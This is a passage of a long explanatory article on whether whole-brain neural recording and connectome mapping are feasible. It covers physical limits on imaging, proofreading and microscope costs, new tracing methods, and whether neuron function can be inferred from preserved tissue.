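One proposal for reducing the heat from imaging is to use quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb pairs of photons far more readily than proteins do. They could bring fast two-photon imaging of a whole mouse brain down to about 100 milliwatts, which is still 2.5 times the limit. Researchers had used quantum dots for imaging in living animals by 2013, but they would need to get the dots into neurons all over the brain and make their glow depend on voltage.

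Neurons could also produce their own light, as fireflies do, so no laser would be needed. Marblestone and colleagues calculated that a whole mouse brain would emit only a tenth of a milliwatt of light. Each neuron would have to use about a fifth of its maximum energy supply to glow. The protein they assumed is hypothetical, and it would have to emit infrared light at 1,700 nanometres. Their example from nature, a deep-sea dragonfish, produces light at about 705 nanometres.

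Making the brain transparent would deal with scattering more directly. Ordinary fluorescence imaging might then work at any depth, and by the same paper's estimate for infrared sensors, it would need only about 10 milliwatts. But the clearing agent would have to leave the neurons working normally, and transparency alone wouldn't be enough. Larval zebrafish are transparent and their brains are only a quarter of a millimetre thick, yet the best voltage recording covers no more than a third of their neurons. A mouse brain has 700 times as many neurons in about 5,000 times the volume.

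### Devices in the blood and ultrasonic dust

Blood vessels reach every part of the brain, so wires or very small machines, sometimes called nanorobots, could enter through them. A mouse's brain has more than a million capillaries, and every neuron is within about 200 micrometres of one. The narrowest are 3 to 4 micrometres wide, so a wire 1.3 micrometres thick would fit. But if each of 750,000 contacts sat in its own capillary, more than half of the mouse brain's capillaries would contain a wire, and blocking a large share of them could cause a stroke. A 2013 paper said that threading electrodes through capillaries might work "in theory", but left open whether anyone could deliver large numbers of them.

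Free-floating devices were even further off. Certain immune cells can swallow objects up to at least 20 micrometres across and might carry them into the brain, but the smallest working radio chips at the time were 50 micrometres across. A device could draw power from glucose in the blood, but glucose fuel cells would have had to deliver about a million times more steady power to run such a chip.

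"Neural dust" is a proposal to scatter tiny sensors through the brain and use ultrasound to power them and read them out. Sound travels far more slowly than radio waves, so its wavelength is much shorter at the same frequency. At 10 megahertz it is about 150 micrometres, short enough for many sensors to work independently inside a mouse's brain. About a third of the ultrasound power is left after a centimetre of brain tissue, but a millimetre of bone would absorb more than 99 percent. The equipment that powers and reads the sensors would therefore probably have to sit beneath the skull or over an opening in it.

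At a spacing of 150 micrometres, about 125,000 sensors would fit in the brain, each recording some 600 neurons. That is six times the rough limit for spike sorting. Doubling the frequency would halve the wavelength and make room for about a million sensors, but the tissue would absorb more of the sound. Supplying power is a harder problem. Marblestone and colleagues describe a radio-powered wireless sensor that used 2.5 microwatts per channel and worked at a range of about a millimetre in air. At that rate, 750,000 channels would use almost 2 watts, nearly 50 times what the brain can tolerate. Neural dust is therefore a more convincing solution for getting data out than for limiting heat.

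Ultrasound could also image the brain directly, without implants. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues listed ultrasound as one of the few methods that might in theory record a whole brain neuron by neuron, but called the field nascent. They put the resolution of functional ultrasound at about a tenth of a cubic millimetre, a volume that contains some 9,000 neurons in mouse cortex. Finer detail requires higher frequencies. At 100 megahertz, ultrasound can resolve details of about 15 micrometres, but it loses 99.999 percent of its power in a centimetre of brain.

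### Writing activity into DNA

Most of these limits would not apply to the molecular ticker tape that Yuste and Church described, in which copying errors in DNA record a neuron's activity. The tape would need no transmitters and produce very little heat. A genetic label could show which cell each record came from.

The main difficulty is timing. An enzyme copies DNA at up to about 1,000 letters a second, but each step takes a slightly different time. If the variation is random, two copies that start together will typically differ by about 100 letters after ten seconds, or a tenth of a second of recording. Averaging many copies reduces the error, but Marblestone and colleagues thought that even with 10,000 copies in each cell, recordings longer than a few seconds would be accurate to within 10 milliseconds only if the enzymes were resynchronised. Flashes of light might do this by pausing the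 enzymes, which would be much simpler than filming every neuron.

Space is a less serious limit. After five minutes of recording, 10,000 copies of a DNA record would contain as much DNA as a human genome. Records made of RNA, a related molecule, could run for almost three hours before they contained as much RNA as a cell normally makes.

As of 2013, nobody had demonstrated molecular recording in neurons. According to the paper, slower recordings looked feasible with enzymes like those found in nature, but recording single spikes would require a faster enzyme whose error rate depends strongly on the neuron's activity. Another drawback for input-output mapping is that experimenters couldn't see the responses until the animal was dead, so they couldn't use one result to choose the next stimulus in the same brain.

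### The outlook for mice and people

In 2026, Kording and colleagues still counted scattering, heat, damage from light, wiring and spike sorting among the hard constraints on recording in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues consider a recording of every neuron in a human brain "permanently out of reach". The calculations from 2013 don't support a claim that strong, because they revealed no law of physics that forbids recording every neuron, at least in a mouse. They showed that every existing method fell short by a factor of ten or more in at least one respect, and that some of the parts needed, such as infrared sensors and far more efficient electronics, didn't exist. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious about the mouse, and expect that recording a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron will "likely remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future".

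## How fast preserved brains can be mapped

Most of the limits on recording from a living brain don't apply to preserved tissue. As Kording and colleagues point out, laboratories can divide the tissue into pieces and process them in parallel. A slow microscope only makes the job longer, heat can't disturb neural activity because there is none, and researchers can cut the tissue thin so it scatters less light. The main difficulty is putting the pieces back together.

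### From a brain to a wiring diagram

As the animal dies, researchers pump chemicals through its brain to fix the structure in place, then remove the brain and stain it. For electron microscopy they usually use osmium or another heavy metal, which makes the cell membranes stand out. The stain has to reach every part of the tissue evenly. *The mind of a mouse*, a proposal for a mouse connectome, lists this among the hurdles for a brain of nearly a cubic centimetre.

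A diamond knife then cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, which go onto tape, a grid or a silicon wafer. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* describes a piece of human cortex about 0.15 millimetres thick that took 5,019 sections of 30 nanometres and a year of imaging. A cube with the volume of a mouse's brain would need about 255,000 such sections, and researchers would first have to cut a brain that size into slabs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, samples about a millimetre thick give reliable results, but smooth cuts become harder to make as brains get bigger.

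Some microscopes image the surface of an uncut block, shave off a layer as thin as 5 nanometres, and image the new surface. This keeps the images well aligned but destroys each layer, so nobody can image it again.

Software then aligns the images, correcting for stretched or shifted sections, and identifies which points belong to the same cell. One common type of program, the flood-filling network, starts at a single point and spreads outwards until it has filled the whole cell.

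The tracing has to be extremely reliable. If the images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 of them. Software that made a mistake at only one image in 10,000 would make an average of five mistakes along that millimetre, and would trace fewer than one such axon in a hundred correctly.

Proofreaders look for false merges, where the software has joined two neurons, and false splits, where it has broken one neuron into pieces. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which maps about half of a fly's brain, reports that proofreaders dealt with the large merges first. They looked at each supposed neuron and, if its shape was odd, marked points that ought to belong to different cells so that the software could divide it again. They then joined the largest remaining pieces until the main shape of each neuron emerged.

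### The maps so far

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. They traced its roughly 300 neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. The work took 16 years, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026).

The first map of a whole adult fly brain followed in 2024. UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* reports that 287 researchers, with help from volunteers, spent about 33 person-years proofreading it. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 28 minutes for each of the 140,000 neurons, which is within the range of 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron.

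The largest finished map now covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, which contain over 166,000 neurons. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the map as the result of a ten-year partnership between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia.

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | about 300 | traced by hand |
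| Fly, half of the brain | 2020 | 25,000 | finished |
| Fly, whole female brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | finished |
| Fly, male brain and nerve cord | 2026 | about 166,000 | finished |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | preliminary data | about 100,000 | under way |
| Mouse, 1 cubic mm of cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | about 2% of neurons |
| Human, 1 cubic mm of cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 104 neurons |

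Even a finished map leaves some fragments unattached to any neuron. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, which mapped a female fly's brain and nerve cord, began with fragments that contained a cell nucleus, then traced the sensory neurons inwards from the nerves, and then worked through the unattached fragments that had more than 100 outgoing connections, starting with the largest. Each smaller fragment matters less, but there are a great many of them. In the male fly, *Autoproof* (2025) used software to attach 200,000 fragments to neurons that people had already proofread. This would have taken one proofreader four years, and it raised the share of connections that belonged to a known neuron by only 1.3 percentage points.

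The next brain to be mapped is that of the larval zebrafish. Schons expected its first full connectome in 2026, from a fish whose neurons researchers had recorded while it was alive. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming", although their team had released a preliminary version of the combined data.

Mapping mouse tissue has gone more slowly. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick said it was impossible to get an exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain, along with the firing of all its neurons. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* recalls his remark in describing the MICrONS project, in which more than 150 people spent seven years imaging and tracing about that much tissue. Crick has not quite been proved wrong, because the tracing has been only partly corrected. Proofreaders had made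 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024, according to *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, but they had concentrated on the neurons that particular studies needed. By January 2025 they had cleaned up just over 1,700 axons.

Two projects are now each attempting ten times that volume, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse's brain. Both began under a $150 million programme that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. A $33 million project led by Harvard is mapping 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities seem to have affected its funding in early 2025, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the technical work appears to be continuing. The other, led by the Allen Institute, received about $6.1 million in its first year and aims to image up to 10 cubic millimetres of a loop that connects the cortex with deeper regions.

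### Cost per neuron

The cost of mapping fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. These figures are in 2025 dollars and cover every step from preparing the tissue to proofreading. The worm's whole map cost about $5 million, while 100,000 zebrafish neurons at $100 each would cost $10 million. Schons says the zebrafish project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, including the recordings, and its proofreading isn't finished. The $100 figure is therefore partly an estimate.

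A mouse neuron costs more to map because it is larger and has more branches. Proofreading just the local part of one pyramidal cell's axon in the MICrONS tissue takes about 40 hours, which costs $400 at $10 an hour. A laboratory that hires a reconstruction service pays $500 to $1,000. Schons calculates that to map a whole mouse brain for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron. To map a human brain for the same amount, it would have to fall to one cent per neuron.

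Pyramidal cells are among the hardest neurons to trace, so multiplying 40 hours by the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would overestimate the total. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, or roughly three hours per neuron. From this, the charity estimates that proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

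### What PATHFINDER changes

Google's PATHFINDER aims to reduce this cost by checking the shape of the neurons it builds. It first finds many possible ways to join fragments. A second model, trained on thousands of examples that people had verified, then uses a larger area of the image to score how plausible each resulting neuron is. It rejects combinations with impossible bends or branches, as a proofreader would.

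The reported gain is up to 84-fold, but dividing Wellcome's figure by 84 probably gives too low an estimate for a mouse. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years. Figures from Januszewski and Rieger imply a similar total. They trained PATHFINDER partly on millions of artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors by 4.4 percent, and they calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. If the work shrinks in proportion to the errors, the total would be about 3,600 person-years.

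Dividing Wellcome's 100,000 person-years by 84 gives 1,200, which is too low because the 84-fold speedup is relative to a much slower rate of manual work, at which a mouse brain would take about 300,000 person-years. Compared with Wellcome's figure, PATHFINDER is about 28 times faster. At the same cost per person-year, proofreading a mouse brain with PATHFINDER would cost about $250 million to $750 million, or $4 to $11 per neuron.

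That is still an enormous saving, if it holds up. Google's team tested PATHFINDER on high-quality images of one piece of mouse cortex, and missing or damaged sections are a major cause of errors. Zanichelli and colleagues say other teams still need to confirm the result on other kinds of images. *Autoproof* offers some support from work on the fly. Its model, trained on past corrections, captured 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost.

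### How many microscopes a mouse needs

The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones, each scanning its own patch of tissue. In short bursts they can capture 3.6 billion voxels (the cubes that make up a three-dimensional image) a second. Over months of work, allowing for repairs and sample changes, they average roughly 100 to 200 million a second.

A 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, each 10 nanometres wide. One microscope imaging 200 million voxels a second would need 79 years, so 20 microscopes could finish in about four. At 100 million voxels a second, the 20 microscopes would need about eight years.

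| Basis of the estimate | Microscopes | Years | Microscope-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanichelli and colleagues, 200 million voxels a second | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Wellcome | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, scaled up from 10 cubic mm | 40 to 50 | 5 | 200 to 250 |

The last row comes from the Allen Institute's project, which has two of these microscopes and five years for its 10 cubic millimetres. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need about 90 microscopes to finish in the same time, so even the estimate of 40 to 50 assumes that each would work about twice as fast as they do there. This isn't unreasonable, because the project also has to develop its methods during the five years. But the more optimistic rows describe what the machines could do if they ran without interruption, and nobody has yet run 20 of them for years on one brain.

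Money is less of an obstacle here. Wellcome's $200 million to $300 million for imaging allows $10 million to $15 million per microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million to buy and about as much again to maintain over three to five years.

### Expanding the tissue

LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics) maps the connections between neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore embedded mouse tissue in gels that swelled it about sixteenfold in each direction, which moved details 20 nanometres apart to 320 nanometres apart. They stained proteins throughout the tissue to show the cells' shapes, imaged it with a standard light microscope, and traced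 the neurons with the same kind of software used for electron microscopy.

Januszewski and Jain (2025) report in *A new light on neural connections* that the method works as well as electron microscopy. They helped develop it, so their report is not independent, but the team compared its accuracy with the best electron-microscope results. Labelling molecules in the same tissue also lets researchers tell excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones.

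In one experiment the team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of cortex, a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide, in 6.5 hours. A mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres contains 450,000 such cubes:

450,000 × 6.5 hours = 2.9 million hours, or about 330 years

One microscope would need about 330 years to image a mouse brain, and 33 microscopes would need ten. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) assumes a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which would take one microscope about 370 years. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take one microscope about 900,000 years, or 90,000 microscopes ten years.

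These figures cover only imaging, not the days it takes to prepare each sample, extra rounds of staining for more molecules, or the work of matching sections where a cut has damaged the tissue. Bulk is also a problem, because expanding tissue sixteenfold in each direction multiplies its volume by about 4,100. A mouse brain would fill nearly two litres, and a human brain about five cubic metres.

But LICONN's speed depended on the microscope, and faster ones exist. The ExA-SPIM microscope captures 946 million voxels a second, compared with about 17 million for LICONN, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. It has imaged a whole mouse brain, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per colour. At its voxel rate, a single microscope could image a mouse brain in LICONN's detail in about six years. But ExA-SPIM reached its speed at a resolution of only 250 nanometres, after fourfold expansion. A new lens and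 more expansion should bring this to between 50 and 150 nanometres, which is still too coarse for tracing every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues see combining fast optics with highly expanded tissue as the clear way forward, but nobody has yet demonstrated it.

### Giving each neuron a barcode

Tracing leaves little room for error because one bad section can cut a neuron in two. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives tracing software another way to match the halves. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) describe it as a platform for "self-correcting neuron tracing" using simple light microscopes.

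Viruses carry genes for 18 proteins into the neurons of a living mouse. Each neuron takes up its own combination of genes and fills its branches with the corresponding proteins. Researchers then preserve the brain, expand it fivefold, and stain for a few of the proteins at a time. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations, which serve as barcodes. Two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if hundreds of micrometres of tissue between them are missing.

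In a test on mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single-colour label. The test covered only about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of tissue.

A brain has far more neurons than there are barcodes, so many neurons must share one, but this causes confusion mainly where two neurons with the same barcode touch. Suppose a neuron connects to 4,000 others and every barcode is equally common. The chance that at least one partner has the same barcode is about 1.5 percent with 18 proteins and about 0.01 percent with 25. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 25 proteins would leave about 10 million neurons in a human brain sharing a barcode with a partner, which they consider better than the current error rate of electron microscopy.

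Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of the brain's cells. The proteins also spread unevenly, so the barcode at the far end of an axon may not quite match the one in its cell body. And because living neurons have to make the proteins, researchers can't add barcodes to a human brain donated after death. PRISM might therefore make a mouse map much cheaper, but not a human one.

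### X-rays

X-ray microscopes need fewer cuts and can image several cubic millimetres of tissue in one piece. In 2020 Kuan and colleagues imaged pieces of tissue up to a millimetre long at a resolution finer than 100 nanometres. In 2023 Bosch and colleagues cooled the tissue to very low temperatures and embedded it in a radiation-resistant resin, which let them reach a resolution finer than 40 nanometres, enough to see individual synapses.

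Other groups have imaged whole brains with X-rays, but only finely enough to see cells. A consortium called SYNAPSE aims to image a whole human brain at 300 nanometres, which is six times the width of the thinnest axons. Imaging large volumes in finer detail requires a higher dose of radiation, which damages the sample, and better detectors than exist today. It also requires time at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and researchers from many fields compete for that time.

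### Storage

At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain at 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte, or a billion gigabytes. *The mind of a mouse* gives the same figure, and Wellcome's plan allowed for half as much. According to AIwire (2024), images of the cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a mouse brain, which has about 450 times the volume, would need about 0.6 exabytes, which is between the two estimates.

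A human brain would need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage, over 2,000 times as much as a mouse brain. The world's digital storage totalled about 16 zettabytes in 2025, so one human brain would fill at least an eighth of it. Each additional colour in a light-microscope image would add another 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

One compression method shrinks electron-microscope images by a factor of up to 128 without making the neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the data for a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes and for a human brain to about 20 exabytes. The mouse data would then fit in a fairly ordinary data centre. But compression could discard small structures that turn out to matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that the first whole-brain projects will need to keep enough of the original data to show the vesicles inside a synapse.

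Moving the data is also feasible. Imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression. Experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, already handle about 400 terabits a second after filtering.

### The bill for a whole mouse

E11 Bio (2024) breaks Wellcome's estimate into steps and includes $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the neurons automatically, a step people often leave out. E11 Bio also says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the total, but this is true only at the top of Wellcome's range. At the bottom, the share is about 86 percent.

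The difference matters once PATHFINDER has reduced the proofreading. With imaging at $200 million to $300 million, alignment and tracing at $800 million, and proofreading at $250 million to $750 million, a mouse would still cost about $1.3 billion to $1.9 billion. Computing would be the largest item, or close to it. Reaching Schons's figures of $100 million to the low hundreds of millions would therefore require large savings on computing and imaging, not only on proofreading. Such savings are plausible, since the computing estimate dates from 2023 and light microscopes are cheap.

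Forecasts for the first mouse map differ accordingly. Schons thinks one could be finished in about five years. Wellcome recommended in 2023 that the field aim for one within 10 to 15 years. The Allen Institute leads a centre working towards a map of the whole mouse brain, as part of an NIH programme that aims to have the infrastructure ready by 2033. Januszewski and Rieger, who work on the software that made the optimistic estimates possible, wrote in April 2026 that reconstructing whole mammalian brains "remains far out of reach".

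The cost of imaging a brain depends on its volume, and a human brain has about 2,700 times the volume of a mouse's. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $540 billion to $810 billion for a human brain. Schons estimates about $100 billion for the first human map by multiplying the cost of a mouse map by 1,000, which reflects the difference in neurons rather than volume.

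## Whether function can be inferred from preserved tissue

If researchers could infer a neuron's input-output function from its structure and molecules, they would need living tissue only to learn and check the rules for doing so, and the limits on recording neural activity would matter much less.

For the toy neuron from earlier, this would mean finding how strong each input is, whether it excites or inhibits, how fast the voltage leaks away, and what the neuron's threshold is. Researchers have some evidence on each, but it comes from separate experiments on different animals.

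### How strong a synapse is

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse*, Holler, Köstinger and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then used an electron microscope to find the synapses connecting each pair. They found that a synapse's strength was proportional to its size.

Schuhknecht, a member of the team, gives the details in his doctoral thesis. The researchers attached a pipette to each of two neighbouring neurons, made one of them fire every five or ten seconds, and measured how far the other's voltage rose. Dye from the pipettes spread through both cells so that the team could trace them afterwards. Only ten of the 59 connected pairs gave usable results, mostly because the dye hadn't filled the cells properly in the others. Under a light microscope, the cells in these ten pairs seemed to touch in 40 places, but the electron microscope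 showed that only 16 of these were synapses.

The average response ranged from 0.15 to 2.25 millivolts. It correlated with the total area of the synapses between the two neurons (r = 0.73), and each extra tenth of a square micrometre added about 0.8 millivolts. With only ten pairs, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. The synapses had an average area of 0.071 square micrometres, compared with 0.045 for their unlabelled neighbours, so the experiment provides less evidence about small synapses.

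Average strength is only part of what a synapse does. A synapse releases its neurotransmitter in packets, one from each vesicle, and the thesis uses a standard formula for the result:

average response = N × P × Q

N is the number of sites that can release a packet, P is the chance that a site releases one when a spike arrives, and Q is the voltage rise from one packet. Suppose two connections have five sites each. The first has a P of 0.8 and a Q of 0.25 millivolts, and the second has a P of 0.2 and a Q of 1 millivolt. Both average 1 millivolt per spike, but the first responds to almost every spike, while the second misses about a third of them. In the thesis, larger synapses tended to have a higher P, but size had no statistically significant relationship with N or Q.

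Because the spikes were five or ten seconds apart, the experiment also couldn't show how a synapse changes during a burst, which was central to Miller's objection. It supports using size to estimate average strength, but it doesn't show whether structure reveals those changes.

Earlier work was less encouraging. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers* describes recordings by Markram's group from pairs of rat neurons, in which the size of the response varied 20-fold but depended only weakly on the number of synapses. The group concluded from simulations that most of the variation came from differences in the chance of transmitter release. Their stain obscured the synapses, so they couldn't test whether synapse size predicted those differences. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports a possible mismatch between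 size and strength at the calyx of Held, a giant synapse in the hearing pathway.

Another negative result matters less for mapping. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle. Scholl and colleagues (2021) found that large synapses were no more likely than small ones to prefer the same angle as the neuron receiving their signals. Synapse size therefore doesn't reveal what kind of information an input carries, but a model of the whole brain could compute that from the sending neuron's own inputs.

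### Whether it excites or inhibits

Whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory depends largely on which neurotransmitter it releases. Experts can often tell the two kinds apart in electron micrographs of larger animals, but not reliably in insects. Genetic and staining experiments can identify a fly neuron's transmitter, but they can take weeks for each cell type. They had covered only about 700 of the roughly 7,000 types in the fly's central brain when Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) wrote *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, which identifies transmitters from the micrographs instead.

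Researchers trained an artificial neural network on electron-microscope images of synapses from fly neurons whose neurotransmitter was already known. Each image was a cube 640 nanometres wide, centred on a synapse. They then tested the network on 40,104 synapses from 185 neurons that were not used in training. It identified the correct transmitter, out of six, for 87 percent of the synapses. When the researchers assigned each neuron the transmitter predicted for most of its synapses, accuracy rose to 94 percent. On images of a second fly's brain, the figures were 78 and 91 percent.

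This result is encouraging for inferring function from structure, because the images contained information that human experts couldn't reliably use. But the remaining errors won't average out across a neuron's synapses. If each synapse had an independent 13 percent chance of being misclassified, the majority of 31 synapses would be misclassified in fewer than one neuron in a million. The actual rate was 6 percent, so the mistakes must cluster in particular kinds of neuron. In the wider brain, the network correctly identified only about a third of the cell types known to release serotonin. It also assigned dopamine to Kenyon cells, a large group of neurons involved in learning about smells, although they release acetylcholine.

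*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* extends the method to eight transmitters, using 16,448 neurons for training and 4,124 for testing. Better training data may fix some of the errors, but the transmitter alone doesn't always determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits. That also depends on the receiving neuron's receptors, as *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* points out. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, which maps the whole fly brain, uses a general rule that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit. It also assumes that each neuron releases only one of the six transmitters, although some fly neurons release more than one.

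### How the cell itself responds

A neuron's leak and threshold depend heavily on its ion channels, and its active genes give clues to which channels it makes. Patch-seq can test how good these clues are by measuring gene activity and electrical behaviour in the same cell. Kording and colleagues cite such studies as evidence that gene activity predicts a neuron's electrical behaviour, even among interneurons (mostly inhibitory cells that connect to others nearby) of the same broad class. Gene activity also partly indicates which neighbours a neuron connects to.

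These predictions are also easier to use now that software can fit detailed neuron models to the shapes and electrical recordings of many cells, so researchers don't have to adjust every model by hand.

However, gene activity doesn't show where in the cell the channels end up. Kording and colleagues say that channels are usually not spread evenly over a neuron, though modellers usually assume they are. A channel far out on a branch affects different inputs than one near the cell body does, so a model would also need the channels' positions, some of which expansion microscopy could supply.

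### A compiler for brain tissue

In March 2026, Kording and 24 co-authors proposed combining such clues in an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler". Ultrastructure is detail too fine to see with an ordinary light microscope. The compiler would turn images of tissue into numbers that a simulation can use, much as a software compiler turns code that people write into instructions that a computer can run.

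The compiler would take as input the wiring, the shapes of the neurons, the molecules at each location, and background information about the sample. For each synapse and stretch of neuron, it would estimate properties such as how much current flows, how quickly the current starts and stops, and how the response varies at random and changes with use. Each estimate would come with a measure of uncertainty. For example, the compiler might predict with 90 percent confidence that a synapse adds 0.5 to 0.9 millivolts. If its uncertainty is well calibrated, nine out of ten such ranges will contain the true value.

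To train the compiler, researchers would perturb living cells with light, drugs or genetic changes, measure the responses, then preserve and image the same tissue. A machine-learning program could learn to predict the numbers directly from the images, or it could first extract features such as synapse size and receptor count and use them in a conventional biophysical model.

This training wouldn't require recordings of a whole brain. Anyone who knows every weight, leak and threshold in a network of toy neurons can calculate how the network will behave without observing it. Inferring those values from the network's activity is much harder, since different parts can produce similar activity. The compiler would therefore learn from individual synapses and branches, which experimenters can test in slices or dishes rather than deep in a living brain. If the same structural rule applied to all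 synapses of one kind, a small sample would be enough to predict the rest.

Kording and colleagues want laboratories to agree on tests before anyone announces results. The tests would cover conditions that the compiler had not met in training:

| Level | What the compiler must predict | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Size and timing of responses, their random variation, and short-term changes with use | Drugs and other changes that affect neurotransmitter release |
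| Cell | Firing rate for a given input current, response to weak inputs, and adaptation to steady ones | New cell types and drugs that alter ion channels |
| Circuit | Changes in firing rates and synchrony across many neurons | Stimulation with light or through the senses |

Passing the synapse test would answer much of Miller's objection, because the test includes the short-term changes that he thought a connectome would miss.

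The paper suggests the retina as the first trial. Experimenters control the light that enters it and can record the spikes that leave it, its cell types are well known, and detailed molecular maps of it are within reach. According to the paper, "the program fails" if the compiler doesn't work even there. Success would be less conclusive because, as the paper also warns, structure might predict function only in highly regular circuits. The mammalian cortex is more variable, and collecting enough data to predict its behaviour may not be practical.

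Boyden and Körding propose the worm *C. elegans* as another test. Its wiring is already known, so researchers could check whether adding molecular information improves predictions over wiring alone. They suggest removing an ion channel from a simulated worm and comparing the result with a real worm gene-edited to lack the same channel.

### What preserved tissue may not show

The proposal lists many ways it could fail. Several of its authors, including Boyden, Marblestone and Januszewski, work on the tools it would use, so the list doesn't come from people who want the plan to fail.

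Preserving a brain captures it at a single moment. The spikes at that moment matter little for input-output mapping, because an input-output function has to cover all patterns of input. Slower chemical changes matter more, such as when cells attach phosphate groups to proteins to change how the proteins work. Current antibodies may not detect some of these changes, and others may disappear after death. A synapse's history affects how easily it changes, but nobody knows how much of that history leaves a visible trace.

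Finding a molecule in the right place doesn't prove that it works. A synapse can look normal in an electron micrograph but be silent, and a receptor contributes only if the cell has assembled and anchored it properly. In simulations that Schuhknecht describes, a packet of neurotransmitter activates receptors only within about 125 nanometres of its release site. Experiments have also shown that a synapse weakens when its receptors no longer line up with the release sites. Two synapses with the same number of receptors can therefore have different strengths. Expansion microscopy can show at least some of this arrangement, but nobody knows how fine the images must be or how many kinds of molecule they must include.

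Chemical signals outside synapses are a larger gap in structural maps. Eckstein and colleagues report that the fly has about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones. Neurons package them in large, dark-centred vesicles that are visible in electron microscope images, but the images don't directly show which peptide is inside. A peptide can also act on neurons that share no synapse with the one that released it, and a wiring diagram doesn't show those effects. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* says that the field has no robust way to detect this kind of modulation.

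The effects can be large even in a simple cell. The toy neuron does not fire when spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, but if a neuromodulator lowered its threshold from 10 to 5, it would fire at the second spike. A map of its synapses would be the same in both cases.

Kording and colleagues would handle this by testing samples under different levels of neuromodulators. The compiler could then make a separate prediction for each level, using the receptors in the tissue to estimate how sensitive a neuron is. This would replace an unknown fixed value with a known rule, but a whole-brain model would still have to calculate when each neuromodulator is released and how far it spreads. Astrocytes (a type of support cell), blood vessels and the fluid between cells might also affect signalling, and molecular images may not capture all of these effects.

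Even a fairly accurate compiler would make small errors at billions of synapses. If a neuron had 1,000 equal inputs and the compiler misjudged each by about 30 percent, independently and at random, the error in their sum would be only about 1 percent. Errors that many synapses share are more dangerous because they don't cancel out. Suppose a neuron receives 100 units of excitation and 90 of inhibition, which leaves 10. If the compiler overestimates all the excitation by 5 percent, the difference becomes 15, which is 50 percent too high. Kording and colleagues note that artificial neural networks still work when engineers store their connection strengths less precisely, but say that nobody knows whether the same is true of brains.

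A compiler might also fail on another brain region or species, which matters most for people. Many molecules do similar jobs across species, but the same arrangement of molecules may not produce the same response.

### How many neurons must still be recorded

Recordings from some of the neurons in a living brain could correct part of these errors. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many neurons this would take. They used an artificial network, the "teacher", to represent a real brain. A second network, the "student", had the same wiring but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a small sample of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the others.

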